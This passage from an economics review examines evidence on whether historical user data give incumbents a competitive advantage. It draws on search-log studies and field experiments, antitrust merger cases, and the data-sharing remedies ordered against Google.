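The effect on competition depends partly on whom the limit covers. Yahoo shortened its retention period while Google and Microsoft kept longer records, and later cited its rivals' longer records as a reason for changing back. The privacy group CDT argued in *Yahoo! Data Retention* that voluntary limits will not last if firms believe the limits lose them business, and called for a law. A law that applied to every firm would remove that problem and also cap the history an incumbent could build up. But a law that covered only cookies might help the largest firms. Miller and Skiera point out that Google and Facebook can recognise people by their logins, which regulators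 were not proposing to limit, while most smaller publishers cannot.

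## Usage logs and field experiments on more data and longer histories

Yahoo and Bing removed identifiers from old searches but kept the searches, so Chiou and Tucker could not measure how much a search engine gains from having more searches. Other researchers have tried to measure this with search engines' logs and experiments on their users. They generally find that more data help, but less and less as data accumulate. "More data" can mean more users, more records of each user, or records over a longer time, and an older firm does not necessarily have all three.

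Even an entrant with as many users as the incumbent starts with fewer records of each user. In a real firm's logs, the number of users and the number of records per user usually grow together, so a study that finds a benefit from more data may not show which kind of growth produced it.

### More searches for the same phrase

Search engines do better on common phrases than on rare ones. The usual measure is the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks on a result or, in most of these studies, on the top result. In *Scale Effects in Web Search*, He, Kannan and colleagues (2017) used a web browser's logs to study two large search engines and found that the rate was roughly 20 percentage points higher for phrases with a long record of clicks than for phrases with almost none.

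Common phrases are often easier, though. Someone who types "facebook.com" wants one particular page, and an engine hardly needs data to find it. He and colleagues therefore followed about 18,000 phrases that started out rare and became popular, with fewer than 200 clicks in the first three months of a year and between 1,000 and 2,000 over the whole year. The click-through rate on these phrases rose by about 2 points (plus or minus about 1) over the first 1,000 clicks, so most of the 20-point gap seems to come from differences in difficulty.

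On the engine that He and colleagues checked, the improvement came mainly from better ranking of pages already on record, rather than from new pages. About 98 per cent of clicks went to those existing pages, and that share stayed constant as clicks accumulated.

Whether 2 points is a lot depends on how well an entrant could do with no data. Both engines had click-through rates of around 70 per cent on rare phrases. He and colleagues point out that if an entrant could reach 60 per cent from the start, 2 or 3 points would be 20 to 30 per cent of the gap between the entrant and the two engines. They also write that a major improvement in the algorithm could outweigh the larger firm's advantage. Five of the six authors worked at Microsoft.

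An engine can also learn from similar phrases. As far as He and colleagues could tell, both engines gave excellent results when somebody first typed "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant", because they already had data on each part of the phrase. He and colleagues grouped 1.1 billion phrases by the pages users clicked on and found only about 118 million distinct intentions. A thousand searches for related phrases were associated with a rise of about 2 points in the click-through rate, although the margin of error runs from almost zero to more than 4 points. An entrant with no record of a phrase may therefore answer it well if it has records of similar ones.

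Another problem with following one phrase over time is that the people who search for it change. When a news story breaks, the first searchers want to read about it and click readily. Later ones may only want to check a date, which they can do without clicking. The click-through rate can then fall even as the results improve.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, avoid this problem by using only the changes in clicks that come from a change in the top result. They sampled 43,991 phrases that nobody had entered on Bing in the year before January 2022, and followed them for a year, through 12.2 million searches. Their method has three steps:

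1. For each phrase, estimate how often users click on each page that Bing has placed at the top, allowing for how many searches the phrase had received by then.
2. Replace the actual clicks with the estimated rate for whichever page was at the top at the time.
3. Estimate how this rate changes with the number of earlier searches for the phrase.

Suppose Bing puts page A at the top for the first 100 searches for a phrase and page B after that. Adjusted for the stage the phrase has reached, the click rate is 20 per cent for A and 26 per cent for B. The method attributes the gain of 6 percentage points to the data, even if actual clicks fell because interest in the story faded.

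The method assumes that extra searches affect clicks only through the results Bing shows and their order, and that the extra searches caused Bing to change that order. Searches for a new phrase accumulate over time, so if Bing's ranking of results for the phrase also improved for other reasons during the year, such as better information about new pages, the method would wrongly count that improvement as a benefit of search data.

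The estimated click-through rate for a phrase with n earlier searches is

α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ).

Here α is the average rate after one search, which Allcott and colleagues set at 18.1 per cent. The value of additional data, β, is 0.56 percentage points. The shape of the curve depends on θ. Every search would add as much as the one before if θ were 0, while a θ of 1 would make the curve logarithmic, so that each doubling of the data added the same amount. The estimate of θ is 0.946, so the curve is nearly logarithmic.

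If Bing had 4.28 times as many searches as it does now, roughly as many as Google, its average click-through rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. By the same formula, the rate would be 22.9 per cent with half its present records and 21.7 per cent with a tenth. An entrant with as many users as Bing but half as long a record would therefore trail Bing by only about 0.6 percentage points, even if old searches were as useful as new ones.

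The gains are concentrated on tail queries, the phrases that people rarely enter. Together, phrases that Bing receives fewer than 100 times a year account for 38.7 per cent of its searches. An extra 1,000 searches for every phrase would raise the average click-through rate by 1.55 points, mostly through better results for tail queries.

Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. They estimated the curve only from new phrases, few of which ever become very popular, and then applied it to all other phrases. When they also allow for learning from related phrases, the gain from having as many searches as Google rises from 1.29 points to 1.49.

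### What a small search engine lacks

He and colleagues wrote that the ideal experiment would vary the amount of data an engine had on the same phrases, but that this was not possible. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, ran such an experiment with the help of Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020, Cliqz produced results for the same set of German queries several times, using the same algorithm and index of web pages but different amounts of data on past searches. Klein and colleagues judged the results by their overlap with Google's and by ratings from outside assessors who did not know which engine the results came from.

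More data substantially improved the results for rare queries but hardly improved those for popular ones. Cliqz's results for popular queries were about as good as Google's. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones, while Cliqz's were much worse. Rare queries made up 74 per cent of the traffic in the data, so a firm that did well only on popular queries would disappoint its users most of the time.

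The German finance ministry funded the research. Because the algorithm stayed fixed, the experiment measured only the direct benefit of the extra records. Klein and colleagues note that a search engine can also use data to retrain its algorithm, so the long-run benefit may be larger. The comparison with Google isolates the effect of data less well than the experiment does, because Google also has a different algorithm and index.

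Cliqz had been building its own index since 2013, according to the supplement to *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* (2025). After about seven years it was still far behind on rare queries. This suggests that the cause was too few users rather than too little time, although a weaker index or algorithm may have contributed.

The results from Cliqz and Bing seem to conflict, but a nearly logarithmic curve can reconcile them. Bing would have to double its data only about twice to match Google's, so it would gain little. An engine a thousand times smaller than Google would have to double its data ten times. The Bing results are therefore weak evidence about a new firm with few users, the case that matters most for entry.

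### Whether users respond to better results

Better results help an entrant only if users notice them and switch. Allcott and colleagues tested this with 2,354 American desktop users. They paid some of the Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks and then asked them to choose an engine. For part of this group, a browser extension reversed the order of the Bing results on the screen, so that the one Bing ranked highest came last.

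These users rated Bing's results lower, but they were only 3.4 points less likely to keep using it, with a standard error of 2.9. The difference is not statistically significant. The true effect could be as large as 9 points, though even that would be a modest response to such a crude change.

Allcott and colleagues then used the experiment and the learning curve to predict the effect of giving Bing all of Google's click-and-query data, the records of what users searched for and how they responded to the results. Google's market share would stay at 88.9 per cent after rounding, and consumers would gain about one cent each per year. The data would improve Bing's results only slightly, and most Google users wouldn't notice because they never try Bing. Even if everybody knew how good both engines were and could switch without effort, the data would reduce Google's share by less than half a percentage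 point.

The experiment measured the response to quality imprecisely, so Allcott and colleagues repeated the calculation with the strongest response consistent with their results. The estimated effect of sharing data was larger but still small compared with the effect of trying Bing. A third of the Google users who accepted the payment and used Bing for two weeks chose to keep using it.

In ProMarket, Allcott and colleagues warn that their analysis of data sharing relies on observational data, so it cannot firmly establish cause and effect. Microsoft provided the search logs but had no right to review the paper. Three of the authors used to work at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has consulted for Google in litigation.

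This is some of the best available evidence on whether prediction quality decides which firm users choose, and it counts against that premise. However, the experiment concerns two good search engines, and people who barely react when Bing gets somewhat worse might still reject an engine that fails on most rare queries. It also covers only desktop users from an online survey panel.

### More records of each person

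A search engine can learn about a phrase from all the users who search for it, and about a user from all of that user's searches. Schaefer and Sapi (2019), in *Data Network Effects*, studied how these two kinds of learning interact. They used 32 days of Yahoo logs from July 2010, with about 80 million searches by 29 million users for 67,000 phrases. They counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top result. This excludes searches in which the user clicks on the top result out of habit, finds it useless and tries another.

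Results for a phrase got better as more people searched for it, and they got better faster when Yahoo had more records of those people, because it could learn more from each search. Suppose half the people who search for "jaguar" want the car and half want the animal. Without records of their past searches, Yahoo can learn only that users are divided. If its records show that the people who click on the car have searched for other cars before, it can show the right page to the next car enthusiast.

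Schaefer and Sapi conclude that their results are consistent with the view that a lack of data is a barrier to entry. Their finding implies that an incumbent has an advantage over an entrant with the same number of users, because all of the entrant's users are new to it. They later published the work as *Complementarities in learning from data*.

How long this advantage lasts depends on how much history the engine needs. If Yahoo kept to the 90-day limit it planned at the time, most of the personal histories in these logs were a few months long, and an entrant's regular users could build up similar ones within a few months.

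Allcott and colleagues compared their learning curve for Bing with these earlier studies. Between 300 and 1,900 searches for a phrase, He and colleagues found a gain of about 2 points, and the Bing curve predicts 1.5. Between 1 and 5,000 searches, Schaefer and Sapi found a gain of 3 to 5 points, and the Bing curve predicts 6.1. The results agree fairly well, considering that the studies cover different search engines and the Yahoo data are more than a decade older than Bing's.

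In an experiment outside search, Peukert, Sen and Claussen compared an algorithm with human editors in online news (*The Editor and the Algorithm*, 2024). Schaefer and Sapi, who describe an earlier version of the paper, report that personal data mattered a good deal to the algorithm's performance but that each additional record of a reader added less. If so, a new site with enough readers can recommend articles about as well as an old site once it has kept each reader for a while.

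At the Chinese shopping company Alibaba, Sun and colleagues ran an experiment that removed personal data from product recommendations. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) reports that both engagement with the recommendations and purchases fell significantly. An earlier version, *The Value of External Data for Digital Platforms* (2023), also reports that the losses were larger for niche products. The experiment shows the value of using personal data compared with using none. An entrant has some personal data from each customer's first visit onward, so its disadvantage from shorter histories should be smaller than the loss in the experiment.

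### Longer records of each product

Retailers use past sales to forecast demand. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) studied Amazon's forecasts. Klein and colleagues summarise its main result as showing that forecasts became more accurate as the records covered a longer time, but with diminishing returns. Schaefer and Sapi add that having more products in the same category made no noticeable difference to accuracy.

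Amazon therefore gains something from having sold a product for a long time, but apparently little from its large catalogue. He et al. found the opposite pattern in search, where records of one phrase help with others. This may be because many phrases lead to the same web page, whereas sales of one toaster do little to predict next month's sales of another.

The result supports the view that historical data give an incumbent limited protection. A retailer that has sold a toaster for three years should forecast its sales better than one that has sold it for three months. But no retailer has more than a month of sales records for a toaster launched a month ago. An incumbent's advantage should therefore be smallest in categories where products change often, such as fashion or phones.

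A longer record contains both more observations and older ones. The diminishing returns could therefore mean that Amazon already had enough data, or that the additional months were too old to help much. The study's main result does not show which.

### Losing a leader's data and collecting new data

Lei and colleagues studied what happens when a smaller firm loses access to a market leader's knowledge and has to rely on its own. They worked with a large Chinese technology company whose mobile app suggests search completions as the user types. The company had launched this feature only in 2020. To make up for its limited data, it paid for access to a leading Chinese search engine's suggestions, then mixed them with its own and ranked them.

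From 17 May to 1 September 2021, the company randomly divided 2.39 million users into two groups. One group continued to see suggestions from both sources, while the other saw suggestions only from the company's own source. Both groups had the same ranking algorithm and app design, and the app did not show where a suggestion came from.

Without the leader's suggestions, users clicked on suggestions 4.6 per cent less often. They made about as many searches as before but went straight to the results page more often. Lei and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent fall in clicks on suggestions reduces clicks on the top search result by 1.85 per cent. Losing the leader's suggestions would therefore have reduced clicks on the top result by a little under 1 per cent.

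Clicks fell by 8 to 9 per cent in the first three weeks, but the gap had narrowed to between 3.6 and 4.5 per cent by the last few weeks. The company made up about half of the initial loss in 16 weeks.

Lei and colleagues attribute the recovery to new data. When users no longer saw the leader's suggestions, they clicked on more of the company's own suggestions, and the company learned from those clicks. The company kept the two groups' data separate, so suggestions for the group without the leader's could improve only through that group's activity. The gap also narrowed among people who were using the search bar for the first time since the experiment began, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that users became used to worse suggestions.

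A random sample of about 23,500 users, with detailed records from late June onwards, supports this explanation. When a person entered a phrase for the first time, removing the leader's suggestions reduced the click-through rate by 1.7 percentage points. When the person had entered the phrase before, the drop was only about 0.3 points. Earlier searches by other people also made the drop smaller, but based on the published estimates, it would take tens of thousands of these searches to eliminate it.

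A separate one-day experiment in July provides similar evidence. The company withdrew the leader's suggestions from about 83,000 other users, whose clicks fell by 6.4 per cent compared with a control group. In the main experiment, at about the same time, the loss was 4.9 per cent among users who had been without the suggestions for around ten weeks. Lei and colleagues present the one-day result mainly as a replication, but the smaller loss in the longer experiment is what one would expect if the company had had time to learn.

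Of these experiments, this one is the most encouraging for entrants. A product about a year old lost a market leader's help and recovered half of the resulting loss in under four months by collecting new data. But the company had about 100 million monthly users of its suggestions, which few entrants can match, and even the group in the experiment contained 1.2 million people. The recovery shows how quickly a large flow of data can replace outside help, and a start-up with ten thousand users would learn much more slowly.

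The experiment cannot show what the leader's old data were worth, because it withdrew a continuing service rather than a stock of old records. The company received finished suggestions, which depended on the leader's algorithm as well as its data, and the leader could update them with current searches.

It is also unclear which searches suffered most. In the 2023 version, Lei and colleagues wrote that the losses affected both mainstream and niche topics, but in the 2026 version they attribute the losses to popular categories. If the later analysis is right, the leader mainly helped with what many people were searching for at the time. At Cliqz, by contrast, extra data helped almost entirely with rare queries.

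### How much the age of the records could matter

None of these studies compares old records with an equal number of new ones. Allcott and colleagues give every earlier search for a phrase the same weight, whether it was made yesterday or eleven months ago. When they include related phrases, they also count searches from the previous year at full weight. They could not go back further because Bing keeps query data for only 24 months. The logs of He and colleagues cover a year, the Chinese experiment lasted 108 days, and the Yahoo logs span 32 days.

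Klein and colleagues varied only the amount of data, but Cliqz's method could also have measured the effect of the data's age. With the algorithm fixed, an engine could rank results for the same queries using a million searches from last month and then a million from two years ago.

The curve for Bing at least shows how large the effect might be. Suppose an entrant and an incumbent have the same number of users and each receives ten searches a year for a rare phrase, but the entrant has one year of records and the incumbent has ten. If the incumbent has kept all its records and old searches are as useful as new ones, it has 100 searches to the entrant's ten, and the formula gives it a lead of 1.6 percentage points in click-through rate.

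If the searches instead lost 21 per cent of their value each year, as Reddit's discussions of world news do, the incumbent's 100 searches would be worth about 43 current ones. This would remove much of its lead, leaving 1.0 points.

A short retention period would remove more of the lead. If the incumbent deleted its records after 24 months, as Bing does, it would have only 20 searches for the phrase and a lead of less than half a point, even if those searches had lost no value with age. But if it had ten times as many users as the entrant, it would collect 100 such searches every year. Its lead would then be at least 1.6 points even using only the latest year's records, and the entrant could not close the gap by waiting.

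## What competition cases reveal about historical data

Firms rarely publish what their old records are worth to them. Competition authorities can demand internal documents and question customers and rivals, so their case files are a useful source. But authorities mostly investigate where they already suspect a problem, so the files can't be used to estimate how common data barriers are. The evidence also varies in strength. A complaint contains one side's allegations, and many merger disputes settle before a judge hears a witness. Evidence from a trial is stronger because opposing lawyers have had a chance to challenge it.

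### Thomson and Reuters: financial history

In May 2007, Thomson agreed to buy Reuters in a deal that valued it at $17.2 billion. Both firms sold financial data to banks and investment managers. In *United States v. The Thomson Corp. & Reuters Group PLC* (2008), the Department of Justice alleged that the merger would harm competition in three products.

| Product | Combined position | Why customers want it | What an entrant would have to do |
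|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals (figures from company accounts) | Two of the four largest suppliers | To develop and test statistical models on many years of consistent figures | Collect data on tens of thousands of companies, build a reliable historical database and learn each country's accounting rules |
| Earnings estimates (analysts' forecasts of company profits) | Over 70% of the market | To decide on trades and test strategies against past forecasts | Replicate years or decades of data and reach agreements with hundreds of banks and brokers |
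| Aftermarket research (analysts' reports, sold some time after their first release) | Over 90% of the market | To find and compare reports from many banks in one place | Win distribution rights from hundreds of banks and brokers and collect thousands of existing reports |

Many investors choose shares with statistical models. Before using a model, they check whether it would have predicted past prices, which they call back-testing. The Department gave the example of an analyst who tests a model on ten years of earnings data. A supplier that began collecting analysts' forecasts in 2008, and did not obtain earlier ones, could not have served that analyst until 2018, however many customers it had.

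An entrant could try to rebuild the history instead, because companies publish their accounts and banks keep their old reports. The Department therefore wrote of the "difficulty and cost" of replicating the data and did not call it impossible. But the entrant would have to find the old documents, interpret their footnotes and convert the figures to a common standard. The databases also covered companies that no longer existed, which matters because a back-test that leaves out companies that went bankrupt makes a strategy look better than it was.

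The European Commission's *Affaire n° COMP/M.4726* (2008) distinguished between groups of Thomson and Reuters' customers. Traders were much more interested in real-time data, while analysts and fund managers worked to longer horizons and preferred historical data. Investment managers had the most complex needs. A long history could therefore protect a supplier of data to fund managers but do little for one that supplies traders.

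The authorities may have concentrated on historical products partly because of where the two firms competed. Thomson had a relatively low profile among traders, according to Agence Europe's *Green light for Thomson acquisition of Reuters*, so the European Commission looked at overlaps in research and asset management. It had concerns there about the same three products and about time series of economic data.

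Both authorities approved the merger on condition that the firms sold copies of their databases, and the firms kept the originals. The American settlement covered Thomson's fundamentals data and Reuters' estimates and aftermarket research. FX Markets' *Thomson gets go-ahead for purchase of Reuters* reported that Reuters also had to sell a copy of EcoWin, its economic database.

The American terms gave buyers much more than old records. Buyers received a permanent, royalty-free licence, the source documents, and the chance to hire staff who had worked on the databases. They could get regular updates for up to a year, or up to 18 months for fundamentals and estimates. Thomson and Reuters also had to help buyers reach agreements with the banks that supplied forecasts and reports.

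The case is good evidence that some customers wanted long histories, because the Department described a specific use for them. It is weaker evidence that the need for historical data alone kept entrants out, because the Department listed several obstacles for each product without ranking them. The firms also settled without admitting anything and before the court took any testimony, so nobody cross-examined a customer about how many years of data would have been enough.

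### CoreLogic and DataQuick: property records

The second case concerned public records. American county offices hold assessor data, such as a house's size and taxable value, and recorder data, such as deeds, mortgages and foreclosures. Three firms, CoreLogic, DataQuick and Black Knight, collected these records for nearly the whole country and licensed them in bulk. In 2013, CoreLogic agreed to buy DataQuick as part of a $661 million deal, which would have left Black Knight as its only competitor.

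*In the Matter of CoreLogic, Inc* concerned property records that customers used to value homes, detect fraud and run property websites. The FTC alleged that a firm needed "several years of national historical data" and a supply of new records to compete, and considered it prohibitively expensive for an entrant to collect both. Regional firms could not offer national data even by pooling their records, because together they did not cover the whole country.

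Old property records stay useful partly because homes sell rarely, so the latest sale of a particular house may be ten years old. If it sold for $200,000 and local prices have since risen by half, $300,000 is a reasonable first estimate of its value. Recent sales of other houses help to measure the rise in prices, but they don't reflect this house's unusually good view, as its own sale price does. Other old records stay useful because they describe something that is still true. For example, a thirty-year mortgage from 1995 could still be a claim on the house in 2014.

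DataQuick's example shows that an entrant need not collect historical data itself. DataQuick obtained its historical data by acquiring another firm, and from 2004 it licensed most of its new records from CoreLogic. With these data, it offered lower prices and less restrictive contracts than its rivals. The FTC argued that a new entrant would not find a seller, since neither CoreLogic nor Black Knight had any reason to create a competitor.

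The FTC allowed CoreLogic's purchase of DataQuick in 2014 on condition that CoreLogic license its data to another firm, RealtyTrac, for at least five years. The American Genius, a trade site, reported that the data had to match DataQuick's in scope, quality and speed, and that CoreLogic could not restrict how RealtyTrac marketed the historical part. The FTC later alleged that CoreLogic had not supplied everything it should have. National Mortgage News' *FTC rules CoreLogic didn't comply with 2014 RealtyTrac agreement* (2018) reports that the FTC added three years to the original period, which was due to end in March 2019.

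One commenter asked for five extra years, but the FTC (2018) replied that three were adequate, given RealtyTrac's existing presence and capabilities. By then RealtyTrac had entered the national market, so an entrant that received both old and new records could compete. It is unknown whether it could have competed with new records alone.

Both American complaints also use a test that makes historical data look like a stronger barrier than they may be in the long run. Under merger law, the authorities ask whether entry would be timely, likely and sufficient to prevent harm. An entrant that needs five years to build up historical data would arrive too late to protect customers from a price rise next year, even if the incumbent's advantage could disappear in the sixth year.

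### Data as a product and data as training material

The earlier sections measured the value of old data by how much they improve a prediction. A search engine's users don't care whether it learned from last month's clicks or from clicks ten years ago, as long as the results are good. Newer records can therefore replace old ones if they produce equally good results.

Thomson's customers bought the historical records themselves. An investor who wants to know what analysts expected of a company in 1999 can't use forecasts made in 2007, however many there are.

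Drift also affects the value of such a product, but through the customer's model. If share prices now respond to profits in a completely different way than in 1999, testing a model on data from 1999 is less useful, and investors will pay less for the data. Change can also make old data more valuable, because an investor who wants to know how a strategy performs in a recession needs data from one. US records from 1998 to 2007 cover the recession of 2001. An entrant with records only from 2004 to 2006, when there was no recession, could not offer that test even if its data were more accurate and covered more companies.

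An entrant could often still rebuild the old records that customers can't do without. Company accounts from 1999 and deeds from 1995 sit in archives, and the obstacle is the cost of collecting and standardising them. Nobody can go back and record what people clicked on in 1999, but a search engine has little need for that data to predict clicks today.

A property website may use old sales both to train a valuation model and to show buyers what a house sold for in 2004. An entrant with enough data on recent sales might match the site's valuations within a few years, but it would still lack the 2004 price. Whether the old data protect the incumbent in this case depends on which feature brings in visitors.

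### Mergers where other firms had similar data

In October 2014, the European Commission cleared Facebook's purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp without conditions. It considered whether WhatsApp's data might strengthen Facebook in online advertising and concluded that a large amount of data useful to advertisers would remain outside Facebook's exclusive control.

WhatsApp had almost no historical data to give Facebook. It did not keep messages on its servers after delivering them, and it did not collect the details about age, gender or shopping habits that advertisers want. The concern was therefore about data flow, meaning the data Facebook might collect from WhatsApp's users in future.

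The Commission asked whether this merger would make competition worse. That is a narrower question than whether data keep entrants out, although the decision is sometimes read as support for the view that they do not. The Commission named Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft among the other firms that held user data. It was reassured about Facebook's power over advertisers because Google had similar data, but Google's data would not have helped a start-up.

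The case also shows that firms can tell authorities what suits them. Facebook had told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically. In 2017, the Commission fined it €110 million for giving misleading information about this. The clearance stood because the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook did combine the data.

In September 2018, after a longer investigation, the Commission approved Apple's purchase of Shazam, an app that identifies songs from a short recording. It dismissed concerns about user data mainly because Shazam's data were not unique, so Apple's competitors could still use similar databases. It compared datasets by variety, size, speed of collection and economic value.

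That list does not include the age of data. The closest item is speed of collection, which describes how quickly new data arrive. Shazam had been identifying songs since 2002, before Spotify existed, so the case was a good opportunity to assess the value of such an old stock of data. But the Commission could clear the merger without doing so if other firms held similar data. The FTC had reasoned similarly in December 2007, when it allowed Google to buy the advertising firm DoubleClick after finding that neither firm's data were an essential input to a successful online advertising product.

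These three clearances are relevant to whether a rival can find substitutes for an incumbent's data, but they are not evidence of whether old data still improve a product, because the authorities did not need to decide that.

### United States v. Google

The most closely tested evidence comes from the American case over Google's search engine, in which Judge Amit Mehta heard witnesses from Google, Microsoft, Apple and others in autumn 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) summarises his August 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising through exclusive distribution agreements. After that ruling, he ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors.

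In the 2024 opinion, Mehta found that several barriers protected Google: high capital costs, its control of the main distribution channels, its brand and its scale. By scale he meant mainly the volume of user data, such as which result a person clicks on, how long the pointer hovers over a link and how quickly the person returns from a page.

Navboost, one of Google's ranking systems, depends heavily on these data. It records which results people click after searching for a given phrase and ranks the successful ones higher. If most people who search for "download windows" skip the first result and stay on the third, Navboost can promote the third. Google trains it on 13 months of data from users worldwide, equivalent to over 17 years of Bing's data, according to a court document quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*.

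Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Bing does in 17 years, or roughly 16 times as much each month. This comparison measures how quickly each company collects data rather than how much it has accumulated. Google has run a search engine since 1998, but its Navboost ranking system uses only the latest 13 months of user data. A rival with as many users as Google could therefore build an equally large training set in 13 months, despite starting a quarter of a century later.

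Bing could not match Google's data by waiting. If it keeps query data for 24 months, as the study of its logs found, it never holds more than about an eighth of what Navboost uses. Keeping everything would help only if old searches lost their value very slowly. By the stock equation used earlier, if they lose more than about 6 per cent of their value a year, Bing's stock never reaches the 17 years' worth of its own data needed to match Google's 13 months. Reddit discussions as a whole lost about 8 per cent a year, and clicks probably lose value faster than text.

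Google's choice to use only 13 months of clicks in Navboost is some evidence that older clicks add little. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president for search, testified that Navboost had earlier used 18 months. Few firms are better able to measure what another year of clicks would add, and Google chose to shorten the window. But it may have had other reasons, such as the cost of processing the data or its promises about privacy. A window slightly longer than a year also covers every season, which is useful for searches about Christmas or tax returns. And other parts of the search engine may still use what Google learned from older data.

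### Tail queries and fresh queries

Mehta found that Google's advantage in scale gives it far more information about tail queries. Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the Justice Department, analysed 3.7 million different phrases from Google and Bing. Of these, 93 per cent appeared only on Google and 4.8 per cent only on Bing.

That figure somewhat exaggerates the practical gap. It counts each phrase once, whether one person typed it or a million did. Many phrases are so rare that they would appear on only one engine even if both had the same number of users. The earlier studies of search logs also found that an engine can often learn from similar phrases when it has never received a particular one. The figure still supports the finding from Cliqz, the small German engine, that a lack of users hurts most on rare queries.

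For rare queries, known as tail queries, a longer history could in principle make up for a smaller flow of new data. Suppose people enter a phrase on Google 16 times a year and on Bing once. After 16 years, Bing would have 16 records of it, as many as Google collects in one year, if it kept them all. The old records would still be useful for a phrase such as "how to remove candle wax from oak", because the answer hardly changes. A stock of old data should therefore matter more for tail queries than for any other part of search. The court's evidence does not establish how valuable such old records are, because Google's system does not use them.

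Fresh queries, which ask about recent events, are different because an entrant loses nothing by having started late. When a bridge collapses in the morning, no engine has any earlier clicks on the story. But an entrant with few users is still at a large disadvantage. If Google receives 16 times as many searches about the collapse as Bing, it can learn in an hour what takes Bing most of a day. Mehta also found that user data help an engine decide which pages to visit and how often, which keeps its index up to date.

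The Justice Department had taken a similar view of scale in February 2010, when it allowed Microsoft to take over Yahoo's search operations, partly because neither competitor had enough current users to learn as fast as Google. It expected that more queries would help Microsoft's algorithms learn faster and improve its results, particularly for rare queries.

### Google's reply on scale

Google argued that the plaintiffs had overstated the importance of scale, because extra data bring diminishing returns. One of its experts, the computer scientist Edward Fox, tested how much worse Google's search results would be if it had only as much user data as Microsoft. He attributed only a small part of the quality gap between Google and Bing to the difference in data.

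Like the Cliqz experiment, this kind of test leaves the algorithm unchanged, so it probably understates how much a rival loses by never having had the data.

Mehta found that scale still mattered in search, despite newer technology. He found that generative AI had not yet eliminated or materially reduced the need for user data, and he concluded that the exclusive agreements had denied rivals the scale they needed to compete.

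Fox's result and Mehta's conclusion can be reconciled. The learning curve from Bing's logs is so flat that 16 times the data would raise Bing's click-through rate by only about 2.5 percentage points. (The study used a smaller gap between the two engines, perhaps partly because the court's 16-fold ratio covers users worldwide.) A 2.5-point gain is small for each search, but it could matter to Apple or Samsung when they choose a default engine for millions of phones. The gain would be larger for an entrant with far fewer users than Bing.

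Evidence from the later hearings on remedies suggests that search engines need less data than before. Mehta's opinion of September 2025 described RankEmbedBERT, a newer Google ranking model that represents the meaning of words and does not have to memorise each phrase. Google trained it on part of 70 days of search logs and on scores from human raters. It gave better results than earlier ranking models with a hundredth of the data, and it helped particularly with tail queries.

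This model's 70-day window is even shorter than Navboost's 13 months, so the model gives even less support to the idea that a long history protects Google. It also weakens the argument that the flow of new data protects Google, but by less than the figure of one-hundredth suggests. Google receives as many searches in 70 days as Bing does in about three years, and it uses the newer model alongside Navboost, which still needs 13 months of data.

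### How much data explain Google's position

The court's findings on distribution make it hard to say how much of Google's position comes from better predictions. Bing is the default engine on Microsoft's Edge browser and receives about 80 per cent of searches there. Across all devices in the United States, Google received nearly 90 per cent of searches in 2020. Some Edge users may simply prefer Microsoft's products, but Mehta did not think that could explain the whole difference. If many people stay with the default engine, few of them will switch because of a moderate gap in quality.

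Google's payments also suggest that its accumulated data did not make its position safe. In 2021, it paid $26.3 billion to Apple, phone makers, browser developers and others, mostly to be the default search engine. If its old data had been enough to protect it, Google would have had less reason to pay so much every year for new searches. The payments do not measure the data's value, though, because searches also bring in advertising revenue, and Google would have paid something for that revenue even if it had learned nothing from the clicks.

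## Antitrust remedies: a single copy of old data or a continuing supply

A court or regulator that wants to help a dominant firm's rivals can order the firm to hand over a copy of its data or to keep supplying new data as it collects them. It can also ban the exclusive deals that keep users away from rivals, so that rivals collect more data of their own. Which order helps most depends largely on how fast the data age.

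In the earlier example, an incumbent collects 10 records a year and an entrant collects 1. If data lose half their value each year, the firms' stocks settle at 20 and 2. The table shows the entrant's stock after each kind of order. The last row covers a ban on exclusive deals, assuming the ban brings the entrant enough users to collect 4 records a year.

| Order | At once | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
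|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the incumbent's stock | 22 | 12 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| All the incumbent's new records for five years | 2 | 12 | 19.5 | 21.4 | 6.8 |
| A ban on exclusive deals | 2 | 5 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 8.0 |

The single copy works like a single purchase of data, and most of its benefit is gone after three years. The continuing supply helps the entrant while it lasts, but the benefit fades soon afterwards unless the entrant has used the time to win users. The ban never lets the entrant fully catch up with the incumbent, but its effect does not fade.

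If data lose only 5 per cent of their value a year, a single copy of the old data is worth more than five years of new records. The incumbent's stock is then 200, and after five years an entrant that received a copy still has the equivalent of 175 records, compared with 65 for an entrant that received only the new records.

### The American order against Google

In September 2025, Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share data with competitors. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) set out the details that December. The order runs for six years and covers two sets of data.

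One set of data describes Google's index, the database of web pages that its search engine can return. For every page, Google must supply the address, the times when it first saw the page and last crawled (visited) it, a spam score and a device type. It must also mark duplicates. A competitor gets this list only once, at marginal cost, within 30 days of qualifying. The plaintiffs had asked for regular updates and for signals of each page's popularity and quality, but Mehta refused both, according to Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*.

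The other set is the user data behind two of Google's systems, GLUE and RankEmbed. Google must release these data "at least twice", also at marginal cost. The court will set the number and timing of the releases after consulting the plaintiffs and a technical committee, and any cap on the number will depend partly on how useful the data still are after they are treated to protect privacy. The judgment guarantees only two releases, although the National Taxpayers Union, which raised privacy concerns about the ruling, described this sharing as ongoing.

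To qualify, a competitor must meet data security standards, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to invest and compete. It must requalify every year. An AI company can qualify if one of its product's main functions is answering questions on a wide range of topics. Recipients may not sell or pass on the data without permission.

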